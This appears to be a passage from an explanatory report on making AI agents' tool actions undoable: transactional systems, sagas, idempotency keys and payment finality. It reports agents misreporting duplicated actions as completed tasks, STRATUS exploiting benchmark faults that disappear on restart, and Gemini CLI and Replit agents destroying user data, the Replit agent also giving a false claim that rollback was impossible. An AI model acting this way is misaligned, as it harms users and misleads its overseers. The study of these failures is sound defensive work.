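The comparison with the other methods depends on how the faults occur. A 30 percent fault rate is a stress test, since a task with ten calls would have at least one fault about 97 percent of the time. When faults came in bursts, at about 12 percent overall, Atomix completed 67 percent of the tasks and an agent without transactions completed 60 percent. On a different set of tasks that used websites, locks with a log and rollback completed 48 percent at the 30 percent fault rate, not far behind Atomix's 57 percent. The researchers wrote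 their own versions of the competing methods, so the results do not measure any commercial product.

The damage was especially clear when a tool carried out a request but its reply got lost. The agent then received an error and could repeat something that had already happened, a problem like that of the power failure at the cash machine. When the researchers introduced only this fault, on 10 percent of calls, Atomix completed 63 percent of the tasks and an agent with no transactions completed 30 percent.

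The zero in the email test covers only emails that were invalid because their transactions had aborted. The researchers did not test whether Atomix could detect a bad email in a transaction that otherwise succeeded, and by itself it can't. If the agent emails the wrong Ana Silva and every call succeeds, Atomix alone will deliver the email. In a separate test, Atomix committed all 22 transactions whose content was wrong. When the researchers added a content check before each commit, it committed none of them.

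### Checking a whole task with Cordon

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) focuses on this missing check. In its example, an agent investigating an outage reads log files, one of which contains a secret key. It then summarises them, writes a note and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Each step looks reasonable, and an observer can tell that the agent is about to disclose the key only by following it from the log file through the summary to the message.

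Cordon waits until the end of the task and then examines all the effects together. It has three main parts:

- Shadow state is a private version of the agent's files. The agent's edits and deletions go there, and its later reads include them, while everyone else still sees the original files.
- The effect outbox holds messages and other outward actions, with a record of their destination and of what the agent used to produce them.
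- The validation step traces how information moved through the task and applies a set of rules. For example, nothing derived from a secret may go to an unauthorised destination, and text from an untrusted source may not lead to a change in a sensitive file.

If the task passes, Cordon copies the approved changes into the real folder and releases the outbox. If it fails, Cordon discards the changes and the outbox. It can also ask a person to approve a particular action.

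Shadow state would suit a case like the script that deleted 48,218 files. Cordon runs a command in a temporary copy of the working folder and lets it write only there, so the script should not have been able to delete files in the live project by following links to it. If the script had deleted thousands of files inside the copy, validation could have rejected the result for exceeding a limit on deletions. This is partly hypothetical, because Cordon's prototype runs on macOS and Linux and the developer was using Windows.

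Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect. A plain agent committed the harmful effect every time. Cordon stopped all 45, whereas existing kinds of defence stopped 14 before the commit, detected five only afterwards and missed 26.

The design of the workflows makes this result less impressive. They pair each of nine categories of existing defence, such as prompt filters, sandboxes and output scanners, with each of five families of risk (writing to sensitive files, doing so through a command, sending out a secret, sending out something derived from a secret, and deleting many files at once). The figure of 14 is therefore a total across 45 combinations, each testing one category of defence against one risk. It doesn't show what would happen if a firm used several defences together, as many do. The five risks are also ones that Cordon's rules specifically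 address, so its perfect score shows that the system does what its designers intended, but not how many real accidents it would prevent.

All 45 workflows were harmful, so they also can't show how often Cordon would block harmless work. On two sets of harmless tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it (90 against 87.5 percent on one set, and 100 percent for both on the other). When a person approved every risky action, the average time for the harmful workflows rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds.

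Chen and colleagues compared Cordon's rollback with Git in 15 trials. In each, they let an agent damage the contents of a folder, undid the damage and tried to continue the task. Cordon's rollback took about four milliseconds, and the task could continue in all 15 trials. Git's ordinary restore command ignores files that haven't been added to the repository, so it left a median of 73 differences, and the task could not continue in any trial. Git's stronger option, which also removes such files, succeeded in 12 trials and failed in the three where the agent had changed file permissions.

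Designers also have to decide how much work belongs in one transaction. Cordon uses the whole task, while Atomix uses a phase of related actions. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) uses smaller units for an agent that analyses data. The agent explores, runs some code and checks the result, and its changes take effect only if the check succeeds. Otherwise, the system discards the attempt, removes it from the agent's memory and tries again. A large unit gives the check more evidence, since a secret may travel through many steps before it reaches a message. But it makes other people wait longer for the agent's results, and one failure can waste more work.

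### Reservations as a middle way

An agent doesn't always have to choose between acting now and waiting. Some businesses will hold a thing for a customer before either side is committed. Programmers call this pattern try-confirm-cancel:

- Try asks the hotel to hold a room.
- Confirm turns the hold into a booking.
- Cancel releases the room.

In the trip example, the agent would try to hold the flight, the hotel and the car, and confirm them only if all three were available. If the flight had no seats, the agent would cancel the hotel and car holds before booking anything. A card authorisation is similar because the bank sets money aside before the merchant collects it.

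If the hotel grants a hold, the agent knows that a room is available, which it can't learn from a queue's placeholder. With a hold, unlike a booking that the agent later cancels, both sides know from the start that the arrangement is provisional, so there may be no cancellation fee. The drawback is that other guests can't book the room while the hotel is holding it.

Databases use a stricter version called two-phase commit, which Gray compared to a wedding. A coordinator asks all participants whether they are ready, and anyone who says yes gives up the right to back out and must wait for the coordinator to announce the outcome. While Gray and colleagues were testing the feature in System R, some transactions remained undecided for two weeks. Hotels are unlikely to hold a room indefinitely for a stranger's agent, so commercial holds usually expire. An agent that takes too long to book the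 flight may therefore lose the hotel room.

The main drawback of try-confirm-cancel is that the other party has to offer holds, and many don't. An email provider, for example, has no command to hold a message until it is confirmed. A developer can imitate one by keeping the email in a queue, which is how try-confirm-cancel got its zero in Mohammadi and colleagues' email test. This took about 50 lines of code for each tool, compared with 17 for an Atomix adapter. In another test, an agent pursued several plans at once and kept only the best. The researchers had set up try-confirm-cancel for database records but not for email, and every abandoned plan still sent its message.

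### Mislabelled effects and other ways out

Atomix holds an email only if a developer has labelled the email tool irreversible. When Mohammadi and colleagues mislabelled the tool on purpose, 300 of the 500 emails from aborted transactions were sent. A second experiment tested mistakes in the adapters, with 200 trials for each kind. A wrong class released 17 irreversible effects, and a missing instruction for undoing an effect led to 35. When an adapter listed too few of the resources that a call touched, agents made 66 conflicting changes. Listing too many caused no errors, although it can make agents wait for each other unnecessarily. A developer who is unsure should therefore choose the more cautious class and the longer list.

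This makes the disagreement over labels more serious, especially since Sufi rated almost all of the registry's "restorable" tools as harder to reverse. If an operator copied such labels into a system like Atomix, an irreversible tool labeled "restorable" would run immediately, and the operator might discover the mistake only when trying to undo an effect.

An effect can also escape through a route the system doesn't cover. Atomix controls only the calls that pass through its adapters, and Cordon can't guarantee rollback of changes it can't observe. The PocketOS agent deleted the volume with an ordinary command, so an adapter for a deletion tool would have made no difference. Cordon blocks network access from commands by default, which would have stopped the request to Railway. But if the operator had allowed such requests for another purpose, the deletion might have gone through.

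### Releasing two irreversible effects

Even with perfect labels, no queue can release two irreversible effects as a single step. Suppose an agent has to pay a garage for a car repair and then email the customer that the car is ready and the bill is paid. Atomix holds both actions until the transaction commits. It then releases the payment, which goes through, but the mail server rejects the email. The firm can no longer abort the transaction, because the garage already has the money.

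Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that software on the agent's side can't solve this. The bank and the mail server would both have to take part in a shared commit, which ordinary web services and mail servers don't support. Atomix retries the second effect a limited number of times. If the effect still fails, Atomix stops and records which effects went through.

The operator can at least choose which effect to release first. It is better to release the payment before the email, because if the email fails, a clerk can send it later and it will still be accurate, whereas if the email goes first and the payment fails, the customer has read a false statement. It also helps to start with the effect most likely to fail, because if it does, nothing irreversible has happened yet. If these considerations conflict, the firm has to decide which half-finished state it would rather deal with.

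### When the agent needs the reply

Holding an effect is easiest when it comes at the end of a task, like the confirmation of a trip, but many emails come in the middle. Suppose the rental firm has run out of vans, and its agent has to ask another firm whether it can lend one before promising it to a customer. The agent calls the email tool and receives a placeholder response indicating that the email is queued. The email won't be sent until the transaction commits, which can't happen until the agent has finished, and the agent can't finish without the other firm's answer.

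A placeholder can also mislead an agent. If the model treats "queued" as "sent", it may tell the customer that it has already contacted the other firm. Similarly, if the agent queues a payment of 3,000 euros from an account that holds 4,000, the bank will still report a balance of 4,000. The agent might then queue a second payment of 3,000 and not discover the shortfall until the software releases both. Shadow state avoids this problem for files because the agent's later reads include its own changes, but there is no such private version of the bank's records.

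The practical solution is to split the task into two transactions. The first contains the question to the other firm and commits as soon as someone has checked the email. The agent starts the second when the reply arrives, and the promise to the customer is held there until it commits. This lets the agent work with other people again but gives up some protection. If the customer cancels before the second transaction commits, the agent can still discard the promise, but the other firm has already read the question and may be keeping a van free.

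## Compensation for effects that have already left the system

When the customer cancels, the rental firm can't take back the question it sent to the other firm. It can only send another message saying it no longer needs the van. This is compensation, a new action that offsets an effect already committed and may leave a remainder. If the other firm turned away a customer while holding the van, the lost booking is the remainder. How well compensation works depends largely on what other people did in the meantime and on whether anyone can tell that the original effect happened.

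### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed a general method for database tasks that take a long time. Such a task holds on to records while it runs, so shorter and more common transactions have to wait for it. Their solution was to split the task into steps, T1 to Tn, each of which commits separately. Every step has a compensation, C1 to Cn, which a programmer writes in advance. A saga can end in two ways. Either all the steps finish:

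T1, T2, …, Tn

or a step fails after Tj, and the compensations for the finished steps run, starting with the most recent:

T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

Compensating for steps in reverse order matters because later steps often rely on earlier ones. If an agent books a car and then buys insurance for that booking, it should cancel the insurance while the booking still exists.

A saga does not isolate its steps, so other people can see and act on the result of each step as soon as it commits. Suppose an agent moves a customer's van booking from Lisbon to Porto. T1 releases the Lisbon van and T2 tries to reserve one in Porto. Porto has no vans, so C1 has to reserve the Lisbon van again, but another customer booked it ten seconds ago. In an ordinary transaction, nobody would have seen the Lisbon van as free until the Porto reservation had succeeded. The agent could have avoided the problem by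 reserving in Porto first, though it would have briefly held two vans for one customer.

### When others have acted in between

Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, took up the question of when compensation leaves the state as if the step had never run, even though others acted in between. If T is the step, C its compensation and A everything that other people did between the two, the condition is:

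T, then A, then C leaves the same state as A alone

Suppose the rental firm has ten child seats. An agent reserves one, leaving nine, and other customers reserve two, leaving seven. The agent then cancels, which brings the number back up to eight. The firm would also have had eight if the agent had never made a reservation. The cancellation compensated fully for the reservation because nobody's decision depended on whether the firm had nine seats or ten.

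Now suppose the firm has only one seat. The agent reserves it, another customer asks for a seat and is turned away, and then the agent cancels. The records again show one free seat. But without the agent, the other customer would have the seat and the firm would have none left. Restoring the original number was the wrong result here because the reservation had changed what somebody else could do.

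A programmer can sometimes establish in advance that two database operations don't affect each other, but this isn't possible for people who have read an email, because nobody knows what they would have done if they hadn't read it. Firms therefore usually settle for less than the strict condition. Offering the disappointed customer a free seat next time may be good enough, although it doesn't restore the lost booking.

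### Where the irreversible step belongs

For some steps no compensation is good enough, so their position in the saga matters. Programmers distinguish three kinds of step:

- A compensatable step is one that the firm can offset afterwards at an acceptable cost.
- The pivot is the step that settles the outcome. Once it succeeds, going back costs too much, so the task has to go forward.
- A retriable step is one that the firm can repeat until it succeeds.

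The pivot should come after every step that may fail permanently and before the retriable steps, which can be repeated until they succeed. If a step failed permanently after the pivot, the firm could neither finish the task nor go back. If the firm ran a retriable step before the pivot, such as sending a confirmation, it would have to undo that step whenever the pivot failed.

Suppose the rental firm also sells roof boxes online for 200 euros each. For each order, its agent reserves a box, charges the customer's card, hands the box to a courier and emails the customer. The costs here are invented, and real refund rules vary between payment systems.

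| Step that fails | What the firm does | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve the box | Tells the customer that it has none left | Nothing |
| Charge the card | Releases the box | Usually nothing, but 50 euros of lost profit if another customer wanted the last box in the meantime |
| Hand the box to the courier | Refunds the customer and releases the box | A 3-euro card fee, and the customer is without 200 euros until the refund arrives |
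| Email the customer | Sends the email again | Nothing, if the email arrives before the box |

Handing over the box is the pivot. Cancelling after that would cost the firm 43 euros: the 15 it paid the courier, another 15 to get the box back, 10 to inspect it, and the 3-euro card fee. Cancelling because an email failed makes no sense, since resending the email costs almost nothing.

The order of the steps affects the cost even when each step's reliability stays the same. If the firm shipped before charging and banks declined 3 percent of cards, the firm would ship 30 unpaid boxes for every 1,000 orders. Getting them back at 40 euros each would cost 1,200 euros, if every customer cooperated. If the firm charges first and 1 percent of shipments fail, it makes about ten refunds and loses about 30 euros in fees.

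Even a retriable step needs a limit on retries. If the customer mistyped their email address, resending the message won't deliver it, and a clerk has to phone. Agents also choose their steps as they go, so nobody may have ordered them sensibly. Atomix gets a result similar to that of a sensible order by holding irreversible effects until the rest of the work has succeeded.

### When the compensation fails

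A compensation is itself an action and can fail, for example because the agent lacks permission to carry it out. If a firm lets its agent charge cards but reserves refunds for a manager, the agent's charges can be compensated only while a manager is available. It is better to discover this before charging a card, by checking whether the agent's credential also covers refunds.

Other changes can also interfere with compensation, as with the Lisbon van. If the firm cancels a booking while its invoice is still in a queue, the customer will still receive a bill for it. The recovery software in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) will not compensate for a step while an effect that depends on it exists or is still on its way.

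Timeouts are harder to handle. Suppose the agent sends a 600-euro refund and receives no reply within 30 seconds. As with Gray's cash machine after the power failure, the agent can't tell whether the money has gone out, and the refund may still be in progress. Zhu and colleagues point out that a compensation that times out has an unknown outcome of its own, so the agent can't treat it as a completed undo.

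### Idempotency keys

Many payment services solve this problem with idempotency keys. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. A refund isn't, but the agent can make it so by attaching a unique label, called a key, to the request. The service stores the key with the outcome, and if another request arrives with the same key, it returns the stored outcome instead of paying again. Gray's numbered actions worked in much the same way.

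Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, set out what happens after a timeout when a search for the effect finds nothing. Applied to the refund, their analysis gives the following number of payments:

| What the agent does | The first request failed | It is still in progress | It succeeded but isn't visible yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retries with a different key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
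| Waits or hands the problem over | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent can't tell which column describes its case, so only a retry with the original key is certain to produce exactly one refund. Without that key, Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified only if the agent has proof that the first attempt ended without an effect. An empty search result doesn't prove this. Keys also expire, after 24 hours in their test, and a retry after that may issue a second refund.

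Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that an agent can't replace keys with checks, however frequent, unless there is a known limit on how long a request can remain in progress. Suppose an agent always retries within ten minutes if its checks find no refund. This is the right thing to do if the first request was lost. But if the request is only slow and will go through after eleven minutes, every check in the first ten gives the same result as if it had been lost, so the agent retries and the customer receives two refunds. An agent that waited longer would fail in the same way with a slower request.

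Li then measured how often agents duplicate their actions, using six simulated services, nine models and a total of 25,930 runs. The instructions told most of the agents to do everything exactly once. A duplicate counted even if the agent later compensated for it, because a customer who gets a refund for a double charge has still paid twice for a while. For the six strongest models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the results were:

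| What went wrong | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The action succeeded but its reply got lost | 0.5% |
| The action succeeded but the service reported an error | 8% |
| The action was still in progress and succeeded 90 seconds later | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

The strong models usually checked whether the action had taken effect before retrying, which protected them from duplicates when the reply was lost or the error was false. Two weaker models duplicated the action in 18 percent of runs with a lost reply and 47 percent of runs with a false error. When the action was still in progress, an agent that checked found no effect and was more likely to retry. Even GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models in this case, duplicated 25 percent of such actions.

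The strong models produced duplicates in 13 percent of runs when a service offered no record of past actions, compared with about 30 percent when it offered a record but no keys. In most runs without a record, they asked a human operator, who in the simulation could always see what had happened.

Keys made a much larger difference. Li reran four of the models with services that accepted a key for every action not already safe to repeat. Duplicates fell from 61 to 9 percent for actions still in progress and from 74 to 7 percent for requests delivered twice. Agents reused the original key in 432 retries of slow actions, and none of these produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates of slow actions occurred because an agent had sent its first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, in one case by adding "-retry1".

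Waiting is a reasonable substitute only if delays are short and predictable. When every slow action took 90 seconds, a program that made agents wait two minutes before checking prevented duplicates and omissions in 99 percent of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour prevented them in only 84 percent of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. A program that attached keys automatically prevented them in 94 percent of runs and took a minute and a half.

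In 90 percent of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. This is a serious problem for compensation, because people can't refund a second charge they don't know about.

Some models also mishandle keys they already have. Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna the valid key for a timed-out request, along with an invalid one. Luna used the valid key in only 10 of 40 trials when they labelled the invalid one "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when they labelled it "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models made no mistakes under any label. All three ran with their reasoning turned off, so they might do better in normal use. Still, ordinary code can easily store a key and attach it to a retry, so there is little reason to leave this to the model.

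### Choosing what to do after a timeout

Besides retrying, the agent could look for more evidence, wait, work on another part of the task, compensate for an earlier step or ask a person. In October 2026, Zhu and colleagues compared ways of choosing among these options. They wrote 20 small business scenarios, such as a chain of billing steps or a half-finished batch update, and listed 37 combinations of what might really have happened in them. A run counted as a success only if the available evidence showed, before the deadline, that the task was complete and free of violations such as duplicates.

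Four decision procedures, all ordinary code, succeeded in 28 of the 37 cases. Two followed fixed rules, one looked a single step ahead, and one planned up to six steps ahead. Stopping immediately succeeded in two cases. The six-step planner saved four of 192 units in simulated fees compared with one of the rule sets, but took 9.5 seconds of computing time in total instead of 0.14. All four procedures used the same safety check, which blocked any action that could add a violation under any explanation still consistent with the evidence. With that check in place, more elaborate planning improved the results very little.

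The researchers then gave 29 of the cases to two small language models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, with the same safety check blocking unsafe actions. The models succeeded in 9 of 58 runs when given only the evidence, and in 30 when also given the planner's suggestion for the next action. The check blocked 317 unsafe proposals without the suggestions and 123 with them.

This is a large improvement, but the models still did worse than the rules alone. The rules succeeded in 28 of all 37 cases, so they must have succeeded in at least 20 of these 29, or 69 percent, compared with 52 percent for the models with advice. The models had only eight attempts per run, which may explain some of the gap. The test also made the task easier for the decision procedures by giving them a complete list of what could happen, including possible future delays. Real payment services don't supply such a list.

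### Who works out the compensation

The survey *Always-On Agents* reports that researchers who study agents with lasting memory focus more on storing and retrieving information than on controlling or restoring it, and that rollback is the rarest capability.

Among systems that provide recovery, *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025), *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) and *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) differ mainly in who decides how to undo an action and when they decide.

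| System | Who works out the undo | When | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | A language model, along with the plan | Before the actions start | A failed step or a failed check |
| RAC | The agent's developer, the tool's supplier or, if neither has done so, a language model | Beforehand, or after a failure if a model does it | An error that retries and alternative tools don't fix |
| STRATUS | The system's developers, who build it into the tools | Before anyone uses the agent | A change that makes the fault more severe |

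SagaLLM makes a complete plan before it acts. In the main example, a user wants to travel from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne and back for at most $5,000. A language model revises the itinerary until the user accepts it. The system then turns the itinerary into a saga of five bookings: the outbound flight, a Berlin hotel, a train, a Cologne hotel and the flight home. Each booking has a matching cancellation. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system can cancel the train, the Berlin hotel and the outbound flight, subject to any fees, and then replan the affected part.

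Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM in March 2025 on four planning problems and compared it with four language models working alone. One problem was to get a family home for Thanksgiving dinner at 6 p.m., with someone always in the house while the turkey was in the oven. After a flight delay, Claude 3.7 produced a new plan that left the oven unattended, allowed half an hour for a one-hour drive and moved dinner to 6:30. SagaLLM uses separate agents to check plans against the constraints and prevent such mistakes. Chang and Geng report significant improvements in consistency, but the dinner problem tests planning much more than compensation, because changing a schedule that nobody has acted on leaves nothing to undo.

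RAC works without a plan, recording every tool call that an existing agent makes. If a call fails, RAC retries it when the fault looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the job. If neither works, RAC undoes all the earlier calls in reverse order and reports its actions to the agent. The developer can specify that "cancel flight" undoes "book flight", or the tool's supplier can state this in an MCP annotation. Otherwise, RAC uses a language model to find the right tool and its inputs.

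Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and two ordinary agents, one with instructions for recovering from errors. All four ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On customer-service tasks, RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded in at least 97 percent of runs, but handing the customer to a person without leaving side effects also counted as success. In the telecom tasks, RAC completed the work itself in 99 percent of runs and SagaLLM in 2 percent.

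Three harder tasks involved failures that the instructions didn't mention. The numbers of successful runs, out of three, were:

| Task | Ordinary agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs when a machine breaks down temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Schedule jobs when a machine breaks down permanently | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Book three flights when the third always fails, and cancel the first two | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

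The flight task is the clearest test of compensation, and three runs are too few to show that RAC is better at it. When the researchers repeated the task with the stronger model GPT-5.4, all four systems failed every time. They also had to modify the published SagaLLM code to get it to work, so the SagaLLM results may not reflect the original system.

The tests did show that compensation can become excessive. When Perera and colleagues removed the limits on SagaLLM in the task with the permanent breakdown, it replanned ten times and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. With real bookings, each could have incurred a cancellation fee.

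A more worrying weakness of RAC is that it treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensation for it. Perera and colleagues explain that raising an error each time would interrupt harmless actions that have no opposite, such as printing text on the screen. But sending an email has no opposite either, so after a failure RAC could cancel every booking and report a complete rollback even though the customer has already received an email confirming the trip. Waghmare and Sufi's registry instead treats an unknown tool as irreversible, which leads to more interruptions but is much safer.

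STRATUS avoids most of these difficulties by refusing any action that it can't undo. Its agents repair faults in cloud systems, the large groups of computers that run online services. Its tools replace some destructive commands with recoverable ones, for example by moving a file to a backup disk when the agent asks to delete it. Before each repair, STRATUS records the state of the system and measures how serious the fault is:

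severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ express how much each kind of problem matters. After the repair, which may take up to 20 commands, STRATUS measures the severity again. It keeps the changes if the severity is the same or lower, and otherwise undoes them all. In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs a faulty version of a program and the severity rises from 15 to 30, so STRATUS restores the earlier state and the severity returns to 15. A series of repairs therefore cannot leave the system worse than it started, provided that the undo works perfectly and only one agent makes changes at a time.

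On 13 repair problems from a benchmark called AIOpsLab, with agents running on GPT-4o, Chen and colleagues found that undoing failed repairs made a large difference:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| STRATUS | 9 of 13 |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 |
| Further attempts without undoing the failed ones | 3 of 13 |

The best competing agent solved six. The ability to undo is therefore useful even when nothing disastrous has happened, because it gives the agent a clean start for its next attempt. But undoing takes time, and STRATUS averaged about 13 and a half minutes per problem, compared with less than four for that competitor. On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems (50 percent), while the competing agent solved 9 percent. That result is less convincing because in eight of the problems STRATUS exploited the fact that the simulated faults disappeared when it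 restarted the affected programs, and many real faults would come back after a restart.

The severity rule covers only what the formula counts. If a repair clears all the alerts by deleting customers' records, the severity falls and STRATUS keeps the change, unless its ban on destructive commands blocks the deletion first. The rule also doesn't cover what happens during a repair. In another of the paper's examples, an upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 22 before bringing it down to 11. Chen and colleagues call the 22 "hidden" because the other agents never see it, but customers may find the service down. If the upgrade then fails, STRATUS can restore the system, but it can't recover the orders that customers abandoned in the meantime.

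STRATUS also leaves the undo to a simple program that works back through a list of recorded changes, without using a language model to decide anything. Vanlightly gives a good reason for this in *Remediation*: an agent that is wrong about what it has done will probably also be wrong about how to undo it. In July 2025, a user asked Google's coding agent Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked and destroyed the files by moving them to a place that didn't exist. When the user asked it to reverse the move, it looked for the files in the folder it had failed to create. In another case that month, an agent made by Replit deleted a user's live database and told him that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and got his data back.

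## Undo windows in payments and messages

When an agent pays someone or sends a message, its operator usually needs a bank, card network or email provider to undo it, and that institution sets the time limit, called the undo window. The length of the window has little to do with the amount of money involved. A traveller who spends $4,000 on a US flight can often cancel it for free the next morning, while a Gmail user has at most 30 seconds to unsend an email.

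### A card payment from hold to dispute

Suppose a customer books a van online from a US rental firm for $600 and pays by credit card. In the first step, called authorisation, the firm's bank asks the customer's bank, through the card network, to approve the payment. If the customer's bank agrees, it sets $600 aside, but no money moves yet.

The firm can cancel this hold, but the customer has to ask the firm to do it. According to Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method*, a hold on an online card payment lasts seven days if the customer started the payment. If the merchant started it, for example by charging a saved Visa card, the hold lasts four days and 18 hours. When a hold runs out, the customer can spend the money again.

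To collect the money, the firm has to capture the payment before the hold expires. It can capture less than the full amount, which releases the rest, but it usually gets only one capture. After capture, the firm can't cancel the payment and has to issue a refund, which is a form of compensation. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, cancelling before the payment completes is free, but a refund may carry a fee, and Stripe keeps the processing fee from the original payment. A firm without enough money in its Stripe balance can't refund a card immediately.

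The banks then exchange the details of the purchase (clearing) and pay each other (settlement). According to Mastercard's *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide* (2023), most purchases clear within a day. With some cards, a single message both authorises and clears the payment, so the firm has no hold to cancel.

After settlement, the customer can still dispute the payment with their bank. Only that bank can start a chargeback, which takes the money back from the firm's bank. According to Adyen's *Dispute timeframes*, a guide from another payment company, customers generally have up to 120 days to dispute a payment. They have up to 540 days in some Visa and Mastercard cases, such as travel or pre-orders, where delivery may come long after payment.

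The other side can reverse a chargeback. Mastercard credits the customer's bank as soon as that bank files the chargeback. If the firm's bank rejects it and supplies evidence, Mastercard moves the money back. The customer's bank can then escalate the case until Mastercard rules on it, and the losing bank has 45 days to appeal. The $600 may therefore change direction more than once, months after the rental.

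The customer also needs a valid reason for a chargeback, such as fraud, a duplicate charge, a wrong amount or a van that never appeared, and changing their mind doesn't qualify. If the firm's agent refunds the $600 while the customer's bank is charging it back, the customer receives the money twice. Mastercard has a separate procedure for losses caused by rule violations, but banks can't use it for double credits.

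Card networks set the private rules that govern chargebacks. US law separately lets credit-card customers report billing errors. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's regulation, the card issuer must receive the notice within 60 days of sending the first statement that shows the error. A customer who misses this legal deadline may still be in time for a chargeback.

Merchants can lose the free cancellation period without noticing. WooCommerce, a program for running online shops, has a setting that authorises payments immediately and captures them later. But WooCommerce's *Authorize and Capture Guide* warns that this setting doesn't cover purchases made through AI agents. The software captures those payments automatically unless the shop has also switched on manual capture in Stripe's dashboard. A shop owner might believe that a clerk has several days to cancel a suspicious order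 for free, when the shop has already taken the money. Railway's 48-hour deletion delay had a similar gap because it didn't cover deletions made through the API.

### Instant payments and finality

A payment is final when the payment system has completed it and the sender can no longer cancel it. The federal regulation *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service* (eCFR, 2022) sets that moment for FedNow, the US Federal Reserve's instant-payment service. A Federal Reserve Bank has paid the recipient's bank when it credits that bank's account or sends that bank the payment order, whichever comes first. If the recipient's bank accepts the order, it must credit the recipient immediately.

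If the rental firm's agent sends a $600 refund through FedNow to the wrong customer's account, the payment becomes final within seconds, regardless of the amount.

The one exception is that the recipient's bank can take more time before accepting a payment if it has reasonable cause to believe that the recipient isn't entitled to the money. The Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026) gives the bank until midnight, US Eastern time, on the next business day to report its decision. If it rejects the payment, it has to send the money back. The extra time helps with some frauds, but a refund to one of the firm's ordinary customers probably wouldn't arouse suspicion.

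After settlement, the firm's bank can send a return request, normally within 60 days. The recipient's bank may return all, part or none of the money. It should answer by the end of the next business day, or within ten business days if it needs to investigate. Because the sender can't force a return, the 60 days are not an undo window.

The regulation also gives a bank 60 days to notify its Federal Reserve Bank of a payment order that was unauthorised or that the Reserve Bank executed wrongly. This period doesn't cover a refund that the firm's agent had permission to send and that FedNow delivered as instructed.

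Even after the payment is final, the firm may have a legal right to recover the $600 from the customer who received it by accident, because the regulation preserves claims under the law of mistake and restitution. To enforce that right, the firm may have to identify the customer, go to court and hope that they haven't spent the money. But a customer who wants to keep renting vans may return the money after one phone call, even if the firm's legal position is weak.

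Consumers have more protection than firms. The US rule Regulation E lets them report unauthorised or incorrect electronic transfers, and Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z* gives the deadline as 60 days after the bank sends the statement. If the claim succeeds, the payment between the banks remains final, but the consumer's own bank has to correct the error, so the consumer gets the money back and someone else bears the loss.

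When the Federal Reserve adopted the FedNow rules, consumer groups and some academics objected that these protections did not go far enough for instant payments (Federal Register, 2022). The Federal Reserve did not resolve the objection because it concerned consumer law, which another agency administers. The Federal Reserve's board did acknowledge that the "irrevocable, real-time nature of instant payments" makes fraud harder to detect and prevent (quoted in CUInsight, *Fed finalizes rule to govern fund transfers over its FedNow Service*).

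### Batches, wires, SEPA Instant and blockchains

In other payment systems, transfers become irreversible at different times. ACH, the main US network for payroll and bills, collects transfers into batches. A sender may be able to cancel a transfer before its bank sends the batch. The sender can also reverse certain mistakes, such as a duplicate payment or a wrong amount, for five banking days after settlement. The reversal fails if the recipient has already emptied the account.

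A wire transfer is processed individually and is final once the recipient's bank receives payment. The sender can request a recall, but *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive*, from the newsletter fintechpov, describes recalls as difficult in practice. Regulation E's error procedure doesn't cover wires.

SEPA Instant, the European scheme for instant payments in euros, delivers money in about ten seconds. After that, the sender's bank can request a recall, but its success depends on the recipient's bank and often on the recipient. European law also requires banks in the euro area to compare the recipient's name with the account number and warn the payer of a mismatch before the payer confirms. For the misdirected refund, such a warning would be more useful than a recall request, provided that the agent's software stops when it receives the warning.

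On a blockchain, a shared ledger maintained by many computers, payments become final through the technology rather than a bank's rules. On Bitcoin, for example, each new block of transactions makes earlier blocks harder to replace, so recipients often wait for several blocks before treating a payment as final. After that, only the recipient can send the money back.

Some blockchain payments are designed for agents. With x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, a website can request payment and an agent can pay without human involvement, using stablecoins, which are digital tokens that track the value of a currency such as the dollar. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an article by the law firm FBT Gibbons, notes that x402 gives nobody a right to a reversal or chargeback. Many stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, but they usually do so at the request of a court or the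 police, which is little help to a firm that has overpaid a supplier.

A payment can go wrong even when the address is correct. In fintechpov's example, an agent sends a payment to the right address on the wrong blockchain. The amount is normal, the address is on the approved list, and a simulation correctly shows that the transfer will succeed. But the recipient can't access the money because their account exists only on the intended chain. A small test payment, confirmed by the recipient, would have revealed the problem at little cost.

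### Delaying and recalling email

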